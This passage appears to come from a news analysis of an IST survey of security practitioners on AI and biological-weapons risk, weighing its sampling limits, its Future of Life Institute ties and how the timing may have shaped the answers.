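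Respondents were more worried about biological weapons. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported that 70% think AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop them, and that 33% think it will within two to three years. These figures add up to 103%, so some people may have chosen both answers, or the percentages may come from different questions. Hopkins found more agreement among these security practitioners than among the biologists she talks to, who may know more about the practical difficulties. If the practitioners are right, some current models may also have the weapons trait on Sanders and Casar's list, but their opinions about overall risk don't establish that any particular model has it.

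IST did not choose its 111 respondents at random. Even if it had, a percentage near 50 would have a margin of error of about nine points. People who already considered AI important may also have been more willing to answer seventy questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, helped present the survey. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads its work on AI and national security, joined the panel of authors and expert contributors at the launch. There he recommended measures short of a prohibition: better cyber defences for organisations such as rural power companies, detailed talks with China, and more use of the US government's existing powers.

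The timing probably affected the answers too. IST started the survey just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model and closed it before the attack on Hugging Face. People who answered in August might have been more worried about losing control. By October, some of them were working for a government that called every AI system super intelligence.
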